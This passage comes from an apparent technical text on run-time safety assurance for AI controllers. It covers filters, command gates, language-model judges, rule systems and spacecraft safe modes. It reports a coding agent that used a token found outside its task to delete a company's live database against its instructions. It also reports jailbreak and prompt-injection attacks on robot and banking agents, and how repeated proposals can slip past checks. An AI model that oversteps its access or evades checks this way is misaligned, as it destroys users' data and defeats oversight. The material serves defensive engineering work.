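| Implicit, 2 predicted steps | 0.55 ms | 0.79 ms |
| Implicit, 20 predicted steps | 5.6 ms | 8.7 ms |
| Discrete, 1 second ahead | 4.2 ms | 17 seconds |
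| Discrete, 10 seconds ahead | 8.8 ms | Stopped after 60 seconds |

The discrete filter's typical time looks acceptable, but its longest time is too long for the filter to be used. Even at 0.5 m/s, the speed in the approach example, a craft travels 30 metres in 60 seconds. Dunlap and colleagues recommend the explicit filter, but think a better solver could make the discrete one considerably faster.

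They conclude that every design except the discrete one meets the requirement of ten updates a second on all the processors. Their tables support this for safe starting states. For states that might already lie outside the safe set, the explicit filter once took 148 milliseconds on one of the commercial boards, where it typically took 4.4. One slow update may not matter if the next arrives on time, but an update could take longer than the maximum observed in 1,000 trials. The software still needs a rule for what the thrusters do when the filter is late.

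### A wrong model

The filter uses a model to calculate how each command will change h, so an inaccurate model can make the calculation wrong. If half of the approaching craft's braking thrusters have failed, its stopping distance doubles, but a filter whose model omits the failure still computes 7.5 metres to spare at a distance of 20 metres. It then commands gentle braking when even full braking could no longer prevent a collision.

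The problem can be worse if the model is learned. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys learned models that predict the results of actions. It describes how prediction errors can accumulate and how optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If a planner and its filter share such a model, the planner may pick an unsafe command because the model wrongly predicts a safe result, and the filter will pass it for the same reason. The survey lists shielding among the defences, but a shield needs a separate model to catch this error.

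Engineers can allow for a model error if they can put a bound on it. Suppose an unmodelled force might push the craft toward the station with up to 0.001 m/s². The filter can then count on only 0.009 m/s² of braking, so the stopping distance from 0.5 m/s grows to 13.9 metres. At 20 metres h is now 6.1, and the limit becomes:

u ≤ 0.009 × (0.05 × 6.1/0.5 − 1) − 0.001 ≈ −0.0045 m/s²

Allowing for an unmodelled force of up to one tenth of the braking strength nearly doubles the braking at this point, and the filter begins to act at 25 metres instead of 22.5. The craft will therefore arrive later on every approach, even when the force never appears.

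In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (2022), Abate, Mote and colleagues tested this approach on hardware, though with a switch rather than a correcting filter. A person with a joystick gave potentially unsafe commands to a rotating spacecraft platform that had to keep pointing within a set angle. The computer accepted a command only if, under every disturbance within the assumed bounds, the platform would stay within that angle and the backup could return it to a state already proven safe.

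The calculation took about 1 millisecond, which was easily fast enough for a platform that updated its commands about ten times a second. The guarantee covers only disturbances within the bounds, and a failed thruster could cause a larger one.

### No permitted command

The optimisation can fail because no command satisfies all the conditions. One cause is a poor choice of h. The obvious choice for avoiding a collision, h = d, gives dh/dt = −v. The command does not appear in this expression because thrusters can't change the speed instantly, so the filter has nothing to adjust.

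The standard remedy is to apply the barrier condition twice, which produces a higher-order barrier function. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, present software that derives these conditions automatically, because working them out by hand is tedious and error-prone. For the approaching craft, using γ = 0.05 both times, the result is:

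u ≤ γ²d − 2γv = 0.0025d − 0.1v

At 12.5 metres and 0.5 m/s, this requires braking of about 0.019 m/s², nearly twice what the thrusters can deliver, even though braking at 0.01 m/s² would still stop the craft in time. The algebra is correct, but this h does not include the thrusters' strength. The earlier choice, h = d − v²/(2a), never requires more than full braking while h is at least zero.

Finding such a function is harder for complicated systems. An implicit filter avoids the search because the backup's command is available whenever the backup can keep the craft safe. In the docking comparison, the implicit filter took about four times as much computing time as the explicit one.

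Another cause is a conflict between limits. McQuinn and colleagues let their program relax the radio contact limit in such cases. They ran 5,000 simulations from random starting states inside the safe set, and 98.32 percent broke no limit other than radio contact. In 43 of the other 84, the sensor pointed too close to the Sun.

These failures occurred without measurement errors, disturbances or a controller pushing the satellite toward danger. Many came from starting states in which a reaction wheel was near its maximum speed and had little capacity left to turn the satellite.

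In these simulations, any controller could fill the AI component's role, and if the optimisation failed, that controller's command went to the satellite unfiltered. This is acceptable in an experiment but dangerous in operation, because the filter stops working when the situation is most difficult. In their docking paper, Dunlap and colleagues suggest a better arrangement, in which the system switches to a backup controller if the filter is insufficient or compromised by a fault, and stays with that controller until a stated condition is met.

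Ravaioli and colleagues also offer a way to chain filters in order of increasing priority. The first might protect the sensor from the Sun and the last might prevent collisions. Because the last filter acts after the others, it can undo an earlier correction even when another command would have satisfied both limits. A single optimisation covering both limits would find such a command, but it is harder to build and check.

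### Learners that come to rely on the filter

A filter can also operate while the AI component is learning, which prevents accidents during training but changes what the component learns. If the filter brakes the spacecraft at 20 metres whatever the network proposes, a network that coasts toward the station gets the same score as one that brakes, so the score does not train the network to brake.

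Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 networks. They compared training under four protection designs (explicit and implicit switches, and explicit and implicit filters) with training under none. They also varied whether the learner received a penalty for unsafe behaviour and whether it received the corrected command. They tested each finished network 100 times, with and without protection.

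The study's main conclusion is that training with run-time assurance always carries a risk of dependence on it. Explicit switches helped learning most, and a well-designed score was essential. The study is unusually careful, with ten random seeds for each combination. In its attempts to reproduce earlier comparisons of safe training methods, unequal test conditions explained almost all of the claimed improvements.

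Other results show why engineers still train with a filter. *FAITH* (2026) tested a learned filter and found that task performance fell when the network did not train through it, because the network never adapted to the corrections. Safety also got slightly worse. Haroon and colleagues removed the safety override and its penalty together, and their controllers then had to issue commands 1.27 to 1.84 times as often. Two of the three simulated systems also strayed much further from their targets. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the override from that of the penalty.

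The risk from a network's dependence on the filter grows with how often the filter is unavailable. Suppose the filter fails in 1 of 1,000 runs, whichever network it is paired with. A network that outputs an unsafe command in 8 of 1,000 runs before filtering would send one to the actuators about 8 times in a million runs. A network that has come to rely on the filter and outputs an unsafe command in half of its runs would do so about 500 times in a million.

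A penalty for each intervention discourages the network from issuing unsafe commands, but too large a penalty can make it so cautious that it no longer finishes its task. Engineers can measure how much the network still depends on the filter by switching the filter off in simulation, as Hamilton and colleagues did. If the network performs badly without it, engineers have to count the filter in their safety calculation as the only protection rather than the second of two.

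## Checking proposed commands and plans before they are carried out

A safety filter corrects one command at a time, but a planner or language model may propose a sequence of commands that takes an hour to carry out, and the order of those commands may be dangerous. Engineers put such systems behind a command gate, which every proposed command or plan must pass through before the equipment acts on it.

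### From a proposal to a released command

Suppose a language model proposes plans for the heated vessel, which has 100 litres of gas above the liquid. At a pressure of 6 bar, the model proposes raising the set-point to 7 bar, waiting until the vessel reaches it, and then pumping in 15 litres of liquid. The gate works in five steps:

1. It parses the proposal into commands from a fixed list, each with a number and a unit. It rejects anything it can't match, such as "warm it up a bit".
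2. It checks permissions and ranges. The model may request set-points from 5 to 7 bar and pump in up to 20 litres, so both commands pass.
3. It simulates the plan. The added liquid squeezes the gas into 85 litres. If the gas stays at the same temperature, the pressure rises from 7 bar to 7 × 100/85, or 8.2 bar. That would trigger the trip at 8 bar, so the gate rejects the plan.
4. If a plan passes the simulation, the gate obtains a person's approval where the plant requires it.
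5. It releases the commands.

A gate that compared each command only with the current pressure would have accepted this plan, because adding 15 litres at 6 bar raises the pressure to just 7.1 bar. The model can fix the plan by pumping first and raising the set-point afterwards.

The vessel's state can change while a plan awaits approval. If an operator approves the corrected plan half an hour later, when the pressure has drifted to 6.9 bar, pumping in the liquid would raise it to 8.1 bar. The gate therefore has to repeat the state check just before it releases each command. It also has to check that the plan is the one the operator approved. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate for cloud computing that ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the plan and to a counter that advances whenever the system's state changes.

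The checking software can also fail. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) recommends blocking the AI component's actions by default when the software encounters an error. This works on the vessel, where an ordinary controller keeps regulating the pressure. It would be dangerous on the spacecraft approaching the station, because blocking a braking command is itself an unsafe action, so the system there has to default to the backup controller's command.

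### Permissions and state-dependent checks

A permission determines whether a component may ever give a certain command, while a state-dependent check determines whether the command is safe now. For example, the model always has permission to pump in 15 litres, but the check allows it only when the pressure is at or below 6.8 bar.

Permissions don't depend on sensors, so a stuck pressure gauge can't make them fail. Engineers can often enforce them by never giving the component the connection or password it would need for a forbidden action. But permissions are crude because they don't adjust to current conditions. If the gate had no state-dependent check, engineers would have to limit the model at all times to 12.5 litres, the most that is safe at 7 bar.

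An authorised command can still be disastrous. In a hypothetical case from He and Yu, an AI agent has to free up disk space and finds a folder of backups named "active". It takes the name to mean that the backups are still being compiled, but the folder contains the only copies from which the database could be restored. The agent has permission to delete files there and the command is valid, so an access check would allow the deletion. A state-dependent rule could prevent it, for example by requiring that another tested backup exist before any backup is deleted, but someone has to think of that rule beforehand.

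### The Perseverance drives

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes that Claude models had planned. Human rover drivers normally plan these routes by placing waypoints, locations where the rover starts on new instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. According to NASA, the AI analysed orbital images and terrain slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

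*Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own waypoints. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format made for Mars rovers, so ordinary software could read them.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. NASA says this ensured that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. These are different protections, since a command can be compatible with the software and still drive the rover into sand. The number of variables doesn't show which hazards the simulation could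 detect.

The engineers also reviewed the plans themselves and made minor changes. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, images from the ground showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more precisely. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers, and an earlier one, Spirit, got stuck in it in 2009 and never got free.

Anthropic says Claude had not seen those ground-level images. NASA's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners is therefore too broad, at least for this part of the route. Claude probably would not have made the same change by reviewing its own plan again, because the information it lacked was in the images. Neither organisation says whether the digital twin flagged the corridor, and it could have predicted that a wheel would sink there only if its terrain map included the sand.

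Because of the signal delay, all these checks had to happen before transmission. After that, the rover's own navigation system could still steer around obstacles between waypoints. The two drives show that JPL could fit an AI planner into its existing checks, but they are too few to establish how often the planner proposes a dangerous route, or how many such routes the simulation would miss without human reviewers. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time.

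### Automatic gates in industry

Google's automatic data-centre cooling system ran without a person approving each action. Software in the cloud checked each action against limits written by the data-centre operators, and the local control system then made its own check. The local check still works if the cloud software fails or the connection corrupts a command, but it adds no protection against a hazard that neither set of limits covers.

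The learning agents at the Fadhili gas plant also act through a conventional control system, but public accounts describe the plant's checks on individual commands in far less detail than Gamble and Gao described Google's checks.

### Written rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a robot's arm or a program that runs code. Many operators write the agent's limits into its prompt, the instructions it receives along with its task. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against it wherever a hard mechanism is available, because writing limits into a prompt guides the model but can't guarantee that the model will stay within them.

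*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing rules outside the prompt. The main parts of each rule are an event that triggers it, a condition to check and an action to enforce. In one example, the trigger is a robot about to pour a liquid, and the software stops the robot if the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Because the list contains permitted targets, a laptop is protected even if nobody thought of laptops. Other rules ask the user for confirmation, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. The last option is the weakest because it returns the decision to the model the rule is supposed to limit.

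The researchers first tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs code. They gave it 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79 percent. The reported figure of over 90 percent apparently leaves out two categories, whose 58 programs didn't contain the flaw the agent had been told to include. Without them, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent. Of the 31 programs they didn't flag, 22 were in one category, side-channel weaknesses, which leak information indirectly.

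The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. These 58 were false interventions, even though every program came from a risky instruction. The rate of false interventions could be very different in ordinary work.

In tests with a household robot, the rules prevented every dangerous task in ten categories, including fire and electric shock. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The driving rules change settings such as the car's minimum following distance, because a car in traffic can't simply stop. In tests, they kept the car within traffic laws in every scenario.

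These results are good, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. When they had OpenAI's o1 language model write the rules from examples instead, the rules flagged 87 percent of the risky code, caught 71 percent of the household hazards and kept the car within the law in five of eight scenarios.

Machine-written rules can also block too much. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn companies' written policies into fixed rules for simulated customer-service agents. One policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could get past that step. Another rule required the customer's approval for eight tools that only looked up information.

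Their software checks for such defects without using another language model. For example, it tests whether a rule blocks the tool needed to meet the rule's own condition, or refers to information that a tool doesn't receive. It repaired or rejected 37 percent of the proposed rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a shop.

With the corrected rules, the share of state-changing actions that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. The agent took 116 state-changing actions in total instead of 353, but it completed the same task more reliably over repeated trials. In the shop, violations fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The gate relies only on what tools return and what the customer writes, so the agent cannot pass a check by claiming that the customer agreed. Company researchers did the work, and their results concern the policy clauses they tested.

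In another test, attackers hid instructions in documents that a banking agent read, telling it to send them money. A fixed rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in past transactions. The agent never paid the attackers' account, but in 8 of 288 attack trials it misdirected a payment to someone in the user's transaction history, which the rule permitted. The rule also blocked a bill payment that a user had requested, because the account number appeared only in the bill.

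The gate will enforce a policy consistently even if the policy is bad. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which also uses fixed rules, notes the same limitation in its own design and recommends testing rules with scenarios written by other people. It also suggests mutation tests, in which engineers deliberately alter a rule to check whether the tests detect the change.

### Rules written for a robot's surroundings

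A mobile robot needs rules that change with its surroundings, because it can't follow a rule like "Don't block an emergency exit" until it knows which door is the exit. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a separate language model to combine general safety rules with the robot's current map. The model writes limits in temporal logic, and a conventional algorithm checks the planner's proposal against them. If the plan breaks a limit, the algorithm replaces it with one that complies.

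The model that writes the limits never receives the user's instructions, so a user can't directly persuade it to relax them. In one test, an attacker told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard generated a new limit and kept the robot away from them.

The simulated tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking exits and knocking a shelf onto someone. The researchers phrased each request in ten ways and tried it in three environments, for 210 trials per attack. They also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

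| Method of attack | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Jailbreak tailored to the planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreak adapted using RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard didn't reduce success on the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the tailored jailbreak succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. Even if those attempts were independent, this result would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8 percent for RoboGuard. Many were rephrasings of the same request, so the uncertainty is greater.

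Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's checking algorithm always returns a plan that satisfies the limits it receives, but the proof doesn't cover the language model that writes those limits. The model sometimes failed when it had to recognise that a hammer could serve as a weapon. When the researchers prevented it from reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, and its limits don't suit hazards that depend on how the robot moves, such as braking distance, so a filter or monitor has to handle those.

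### A second model as judge

Engineers can also have a second language model review each proposal. This model can assess questions that no rule covers, such as whether opening a database to the whole internet is a proportionate response to a connection fault. But it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the planner, and instructions hidden in the proposal can influence it.

In tests by He and Yu, a single judge approved 18.5 percent of unsafe changes to simulated computing infrastructure, while a panel of different models with different roles approved 0.3 percent. They built the system they tested, so independent results would be more convincing.

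The panel's advantage depends on the judges making different mistakes. If three judges each independently approved 18.5 percent of unsafe changes, and a change needed approval from all three, the panel would approve about 0.6 percent of unsafe changes. If the judges all made the same mistakes, it would still approve 18.5 percent. He and Yu therefore assume that judges from the same model family may make the same mistakes unless there is evidence to the contrary.

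A language-model judge also takes longer than fixed rules. The panel typically added between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, which would not matter for a Mars drive but is too long for the spacecraft filter, which updates ten times a second. Yu and colleagues found that their version of the judge made simulations take 74 percent longer on average, while their fixed rules took microseconds.

For actions that can cause serious harm, engineers should use fixed rules wherever such rules can express the limit. The judge should be able to reject proposals that the rules allow, but not approve any that they forbid. *ToolGuardian* found encouraging results when a language model evaluated structured facts under an explicit policy, but it too recommends keeping the policy testable and open to independent audit.

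### What happens when the AI component tries again

Planners often submit another proposal after a rejection. This can defeat a check that looks reliable when it examines only one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly admits 5 percent of unsafe proposals. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the probability that the check admits at least one in k tries is:

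1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

For 10 tries this is 0.40, and for 50 tries it is 0.92. A planner that keeps proposing until something passes can get past the check without any information about it or any goal of defeating it.

The result depends on how the check's errors are related. If the check makes the same error on every proposal, trying again doesn't change the result. In the worst case, its errors never overlap, and each new proposal adds another 5 percentage points.

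| Tries | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

The same calculation applies to language-model judges. If errors were independent, the panel that approved 0.3 percent of unsafe changes would have about a 14 percent chance of approving at least one of 50 unsafe proposals. The single judge would have an 87 percent chance of approving at least one of ten. Real judges probably repeat some of their errors, so these figures may be too high, but a planner that varies its proposals will also expose different weaknesses.

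Limiting the number of tries and making the check stricter both reduce the risk. With at most ten tries and an error rate of 0.5 percent for each, the total risk is at most 5 percent, however the errors are related. Wan and colleagues propose that the gate compute the whole set of permitted commands at once. Its error rate is then the probability that this set contains at least one unsafe command. If that probability is 5 percent, the risk for that decision is at most 5 percent, no matter how many commands the planner proposes.

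Suppose the spacecraft approaches the station at 0.5 m/s and needs 12.5 metres to stop. It is actually 19.6 metres away, and the AI component proposes to coast for 15 seconds. Coasting and then stopping would take 20 metres. If the gate takes a new, slightly noisy distance reading for every proposal, the component can resubmit the command several times within a second until a reading happens to show at least 20 metres.

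A gate that certifies the whole set first calculates a range of possible distances. Suppose the range, at 95 percent confidence, starts at 19.5 metres. The craft can safely coast for up to 14 seconds from that distance, so the gate rejects any longer coast. The gate can be wrong if the craft is closer than 19.5 metres, but further proposals don't increase that risk because the gate checks them all against the same range. A less accurate sensor makes the gate more restrictive. If the range starts at 18 metres, the longest permitted coast is 11 seconds.

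Shields and barrier functions for single commands already work this way when their model and measurements are correct, because they define which commands are permitted before checking the AI component's choice. RoboGuard is similar in that it derives its limits from the map, not from the proposed plan, but it has no proven bound on the probability that those limits are wrong.

Certifying the set solves the problem of repeated tries within one decision, but risk can still add up over many decisions. If the gate has a separate error rate for each decision, that rate would need to be 1 in 100,000 to keep the total risk over 1,000 decisions within 1 percent. Alternatively, engineers can establish one confidence level for all the distance estimates over the whole approach. If a fixed calculation then determines the permitted commands, the total risk is at most the probability that any estimate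 is wrong plus the probability that the safety proof for the design fails.

This result would let engineers replace the AI component without repeating the safety argument, which is useful because new models appear every few months. The gate would reject more proposals from a worse component, but the bound on the risk would not rise. The preprint also proves that no gate can be both reliable and useful when its sensors cannot distinguish states that require different decisions. It is a mathematical draft without experiments.

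### The no-bypass condition and the PocketOS deletion

The guarantee holds only if the AI component has no other way to reach the actuator. Wan and colleagues call this the no-bypass condition, under which the equipment carries out only a command from the permitted set or the backup's command. The component must also be unable to loosen the check. A gate that skipped its checks whenever a language model reported high confidence would let the model bypass it.

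Even a rare bypass limits how far a gate can reduce risk. If 1 in 100 commands goes directly to the actuator, and 8 percent of those are unsafe, then the actuator will receive 8 unsafe commands in every 10,000 issued, even if the gate never makes a mistake.

In April 2026 an API token, a string that gives a program access to a service, created such a bypass at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It found the token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, that contained the live customer database.

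Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. Backups stored with the volume also disappeared from view, and PocketOS initially restored a three-month-old copy. People arrived to collect cars for which PocketOS's customers had no records.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane later asked it for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model generated it afterwards. The credential better explains why the deletion was possible.

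Railway already had a safeguard that could have helped, since volumes deleted through its web dashboard remained recoverable for 48 hours. But the agent used the token to access an older programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the interface treated the request like any other because it was authenticated.

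Crane and Railway disagree about some details. Crane writes that tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to one project and environment, but acknowledges that the setup process made it easy to create one with access to the whole account. A token limited to the test environment would have protected the live database, but one limited to the live environment might not have if any token that could change domains there could also delete volumes. Railway also says it kept separate disaster backups, and it later recovered all the data.

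After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour recovery period to its programming interface (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). This protects customers even when a credential has too much access, but it wouldn't work for a physical action such as opening a valve.

Railway also offers a connection designed for AI agents, with a fixed set of tools and short-lived credentials that cover only the projects a user selects. These restrictions apply only to requests made through that connection, so if a developer leaves an account-wide token in a file the agent can read, the agent can still use it to bypass them.

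## Safe states and the return to normal operation

Engineers have to decide what the equipment does after a command is rejected. The heated vessel can wait for a new plan, but a spacecraft approaching a space station may not have time, so engineers have to choose a safe state in advance. They also have to decide how long the system must be able to stay in that state. The vessel can stand cold for weeks, while a hovering drone is safe only until its battery runs down.

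### Stopping, carrying on and doing less

A fail-safe system stops working and enters a safe state when a fault occurs. A fail-operational system keeps performing all its functions after a fault, usually because a backup component takes over. In degraded operation, the system continues more slowly, less precisely or with fewer functions.

Engineers can make a sheet-metal press fail-safe, so that switching it off protects a worker whose hand is under the ram. Because the ram is heavy and could keep moving after the power fails, it needs a brake that works without electricity. In a suitable design, a spring applies the brake and power releases it, so a power cut stops the ram.

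An aircraft cannot safely switch off in flight. Its nearest safe state is on the ground, which may be an hour away, so its flight controls must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure, or at least degrade to something the crew can fly until landing. After landing, the same computers can shut down safely. According to NASA's software handbook, a spacecraft's safe state also depends on the phase of its mission.

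For a generator on a power grid, the answer depends on the rest of the grid. When a generator stops, the remaining machines slow down, and the grid's frequency at first falls at a rate of:

f·ΔP/(2·H·S)

Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power, and S is the capacity of the running generators. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply that capacity. With f at 50 Hz and H at 4 seconds, a grid with 40,000 MW of running capacity that loses 1,000 MW sees its frequency fall by 0.16 Hz per second, so reserves have about six seconds to respond before it drops by 1 Hz. If an island grid with 400 MW of running capacity loses 100 MW, the same drop takes about 0.6 seconds, and automatic protection may start disconnecting customers.

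Switching off a turbine can disturb the grid, so "switch off" can't always be the safe state for an AI component that controls one. Handing the turbine to an ordinary controller at its present output is often better, as long as the turbine itself is sound. If a bearing is failing, the operator may have to shut the turbine down and accept the disturbance.

### Safe mode on a spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers call their approach fault detection, isolation and recovery. Suppose a gyroscope reports no rotation while the thrusters are turning the craft. The software detects the mismatch, compares the reading with those from other sensors to isolate the faulty device, and recovers by switching to a spare gyroscope. If this doesn't restore normal operation, the craft goes into safe mode.

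According to NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to practice at JPL, a spacecraft in safe mode ends its stored command sequence, turns off equipment it doesn't need, and puts itself in a position where it can receive commands and, in most cases, transmit. It must be able to stay in this state for a reasonable period, typically two weeks. If the goals conflict, protecting the hardware comes first, receiving commands second and transmitting third. Receiving comes before transmitting because engineers can try to repair a craft only if it receives their commands, whether or not it can transmit.

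A spacecraft with solar panels also has to point them at the Sun. New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in 2015, has a nuclear power source, so its safe modes are designed to keep it in contact with Earth. It normally points its antenna at Earth. Rogers and Flanigan explain in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* that if it has no valid data on where Earth is, it can use its Sun sensor to aim the antenna instead. This works because Earth, seen from Pluto, is never more than about 2° from the Sun.

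Returning to normal operation can take months. NASA's MAVEN orbiter at Mars had trouble with its navigation instruments in February 2022 and resumed normal work on 28 May, according to SatNews (2022). In the meantime, the team diagnosed the problem and developed a way for the spacecraft to navigate by the stars.

Safe mode can itself be faulty. NASA's handbook records that a technically flawed safe mode directly caused the loss of the Lewis spacecraft. The operations team had relied on it without proof that it worked and had not monitored the spacecraft adequately early in the mission. The handbook also describes a risk to the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, which stored several identical copies of its file system. A solar flare could have corrupted every copy, and the orbiter could have been lost if it then needed those files to enter safe mode.

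Equipment changes can make a sound safe mode unsuitable. Space Daily reports that the team operating Integral, a 20-year-old European space telescope, disabled its original thruster-based safe mode after an emergency. The team developed a replacement that turns the telescope with reaction wheels.

Because sensors can raise false alarms, NASA requires that a fault response triggered by mistake not endanger the spacecraft. During critical events, this is only a goal. If a single bad sensor could trigger a severe response, such as cancelling a critical sequence, two independent detections must agree before the response starts.

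### When safe mode would lose the mission

Suppose a probe has to slow down by at least 800 m/s to enter orbit around a planet, and its engine slows it by 1,000 m/s in 30 minutes. The engine must run for at least 24 minutes. If a minor fault triggers safe mode after 10 minutes and stops the engine, the probe has slowed by only 333 m/s. It flies past the planet and can't turn around, even though it may still be working and in contact with Earth.

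For such events, NASA reverses the usual priorities. The fault response must ensure that the craft completes the event on time, and the craft's safety ranks lower until then. In the example, the computer might restart in two minutes and continue the burn. Engineers can also disable some fault responses during the event so that a false alarm doesn't interrupt it.

A flyby leaves just as little time to recover from safe mode. At Pluto, a radio signal from New Horizons took about 4 hours and 25 minutes to reach Earth. If the probe had entered safe mode four hours before its closest approach, the team would have learned of it 25 minutes after that approach.

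The probe therefore had an encounter mode. During cruise, a serious fault suspended the command sequence and put the probe in safe mode. In encounter mode, the software was designed to preserve as many observations as possible without suspending the sequence. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports from a NASA briefing that the computer would restart and rejoin the timeline within about seven minutes. The planners had repeated each top-priority observation and spaced the critical ones to allow for that gap.

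The mode was due to start seven days before closest approach. The team allowed four days to recover from a fault it had never seen before, and most of the essential observations began three days before closest approach (Bowman, 2023, *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*).

On 4 July 2015, three days before encounter mode was due to start, the team lost the probe's signal. The main computer had been compressing old data while also writing the flyby commands to permanent memory, and it could not do both at once. The fault software stopped detecting the computer's heartbeat, a regular signal that it is working, and put the backup computer in charge. Because the probe was not yet in encounter mode, it also went into safe mode. Bowman gives the times of the recovery:

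| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July, 1:54 p.m. | The team loses contact |
| 3:11 p.m. | Contact returns, with the probe spinning and no command sequence running |
| 4 p.m. | A review board meets |
| About 10:30 p.m. | The board's stakeholders approve a recovery plan |
| 5 July, 3:40 a.m. | The team sends the first recovery commands |
| 6 July, 2:43 a.m. | The original main computer is back in charge |
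| About 9:30 a.m. | The team confirms the last recovery steps |
| 7 July | The flyby sequence starts as planned |

The recovery took about 44 hours, less than half of the four days allowed. The team had time for four exchanges of signals with the probe, each lasting about nine hours. It planned three for the recovery and kept the fourth in reserve.

NASA's investigation found no hardware or software fault, only a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the command sequence. The heartbeat check could not distinguish an overloaded computer from a failed one, so switching to the backup was sensible given the available evidence. People then had to confirm that the main computer was working properly. They returned control to it for the flyby partly because they had more experience operating it.

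The probe lost only 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, and none of the 30 was essential. Some were lost because Alan Stern, the mission's chief scientist, chose to give up all observations on 5 and 6 July so the team could concentrate on the recovery.

A weakness of encounter mode is that if a flaw in the command sequence causes the fault, a computer that restarts and rejoins the sequence may hit the same flaw again. The mission accepted this risk after two in-flight rehearsals, in 2012 and 2013, and the project manager said the flyby involved writing no more commands to permanent memory. The team also had the probe transmit a sample of its best data on 12 and 13 July, in case something happened to it near Pluto.

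### The Safety Cage on InnoCube

InnoCube, the small German satellite that a neural network has turned in orbit since October 2025, has a much simpler safe state than New Horizons. Once the Safety Cage switches off the controller, the satellite sits idle, and after a set period the software also turns off the reaction wheels to save power.

Djebko and colleagues chose the limits after analysing how the satellite could fail and how serious each failure would be. They found that it could rotate dangerously fast if the controller malfunctioned, if the wheels lost power while still spinning, or if the magnetorquers received wrong commands. Magnetorquers are electromagnets that turn the satellite by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field.

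The monitoring module runs in parallel with the controller and checks all attitude-control telemetry, including raw sensor data and the state of each actuator. Besides limiting rotation and wheel speed, the software capped the rate at which a wheel could change speed at 100 revolutions per minute per second.

Even with that cap, a person on the ground would be too slow to intervene. By the paper's figures for the satellite and its wheels, a faulty network that commanded full torque around the Z axis could take the satellite from rest to the 20° per second limit in about six seconds. The attitude-control software runs once a second, so the rotation could exceed the limit by up to about 3.5° per second before the next check.

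In the idle state, the actuators receive no commands, so the satellite keeps rotating at roughly the speed it had when the controller shut down. It can tumble safely, but operators still have to slow the rotation before the next experiment, for example with the magnetorquers.

Once the satellite could run experiments outside radio contact, the team also limited each one to 15 minutes, for safety and to save power. A time limit is useful alongside a monitor because it doesn't depend on detecting anything. If the gyroscope had failed and the Safety Cage had missed a fast rotation, the experiment would still have ended within 15 minutes.

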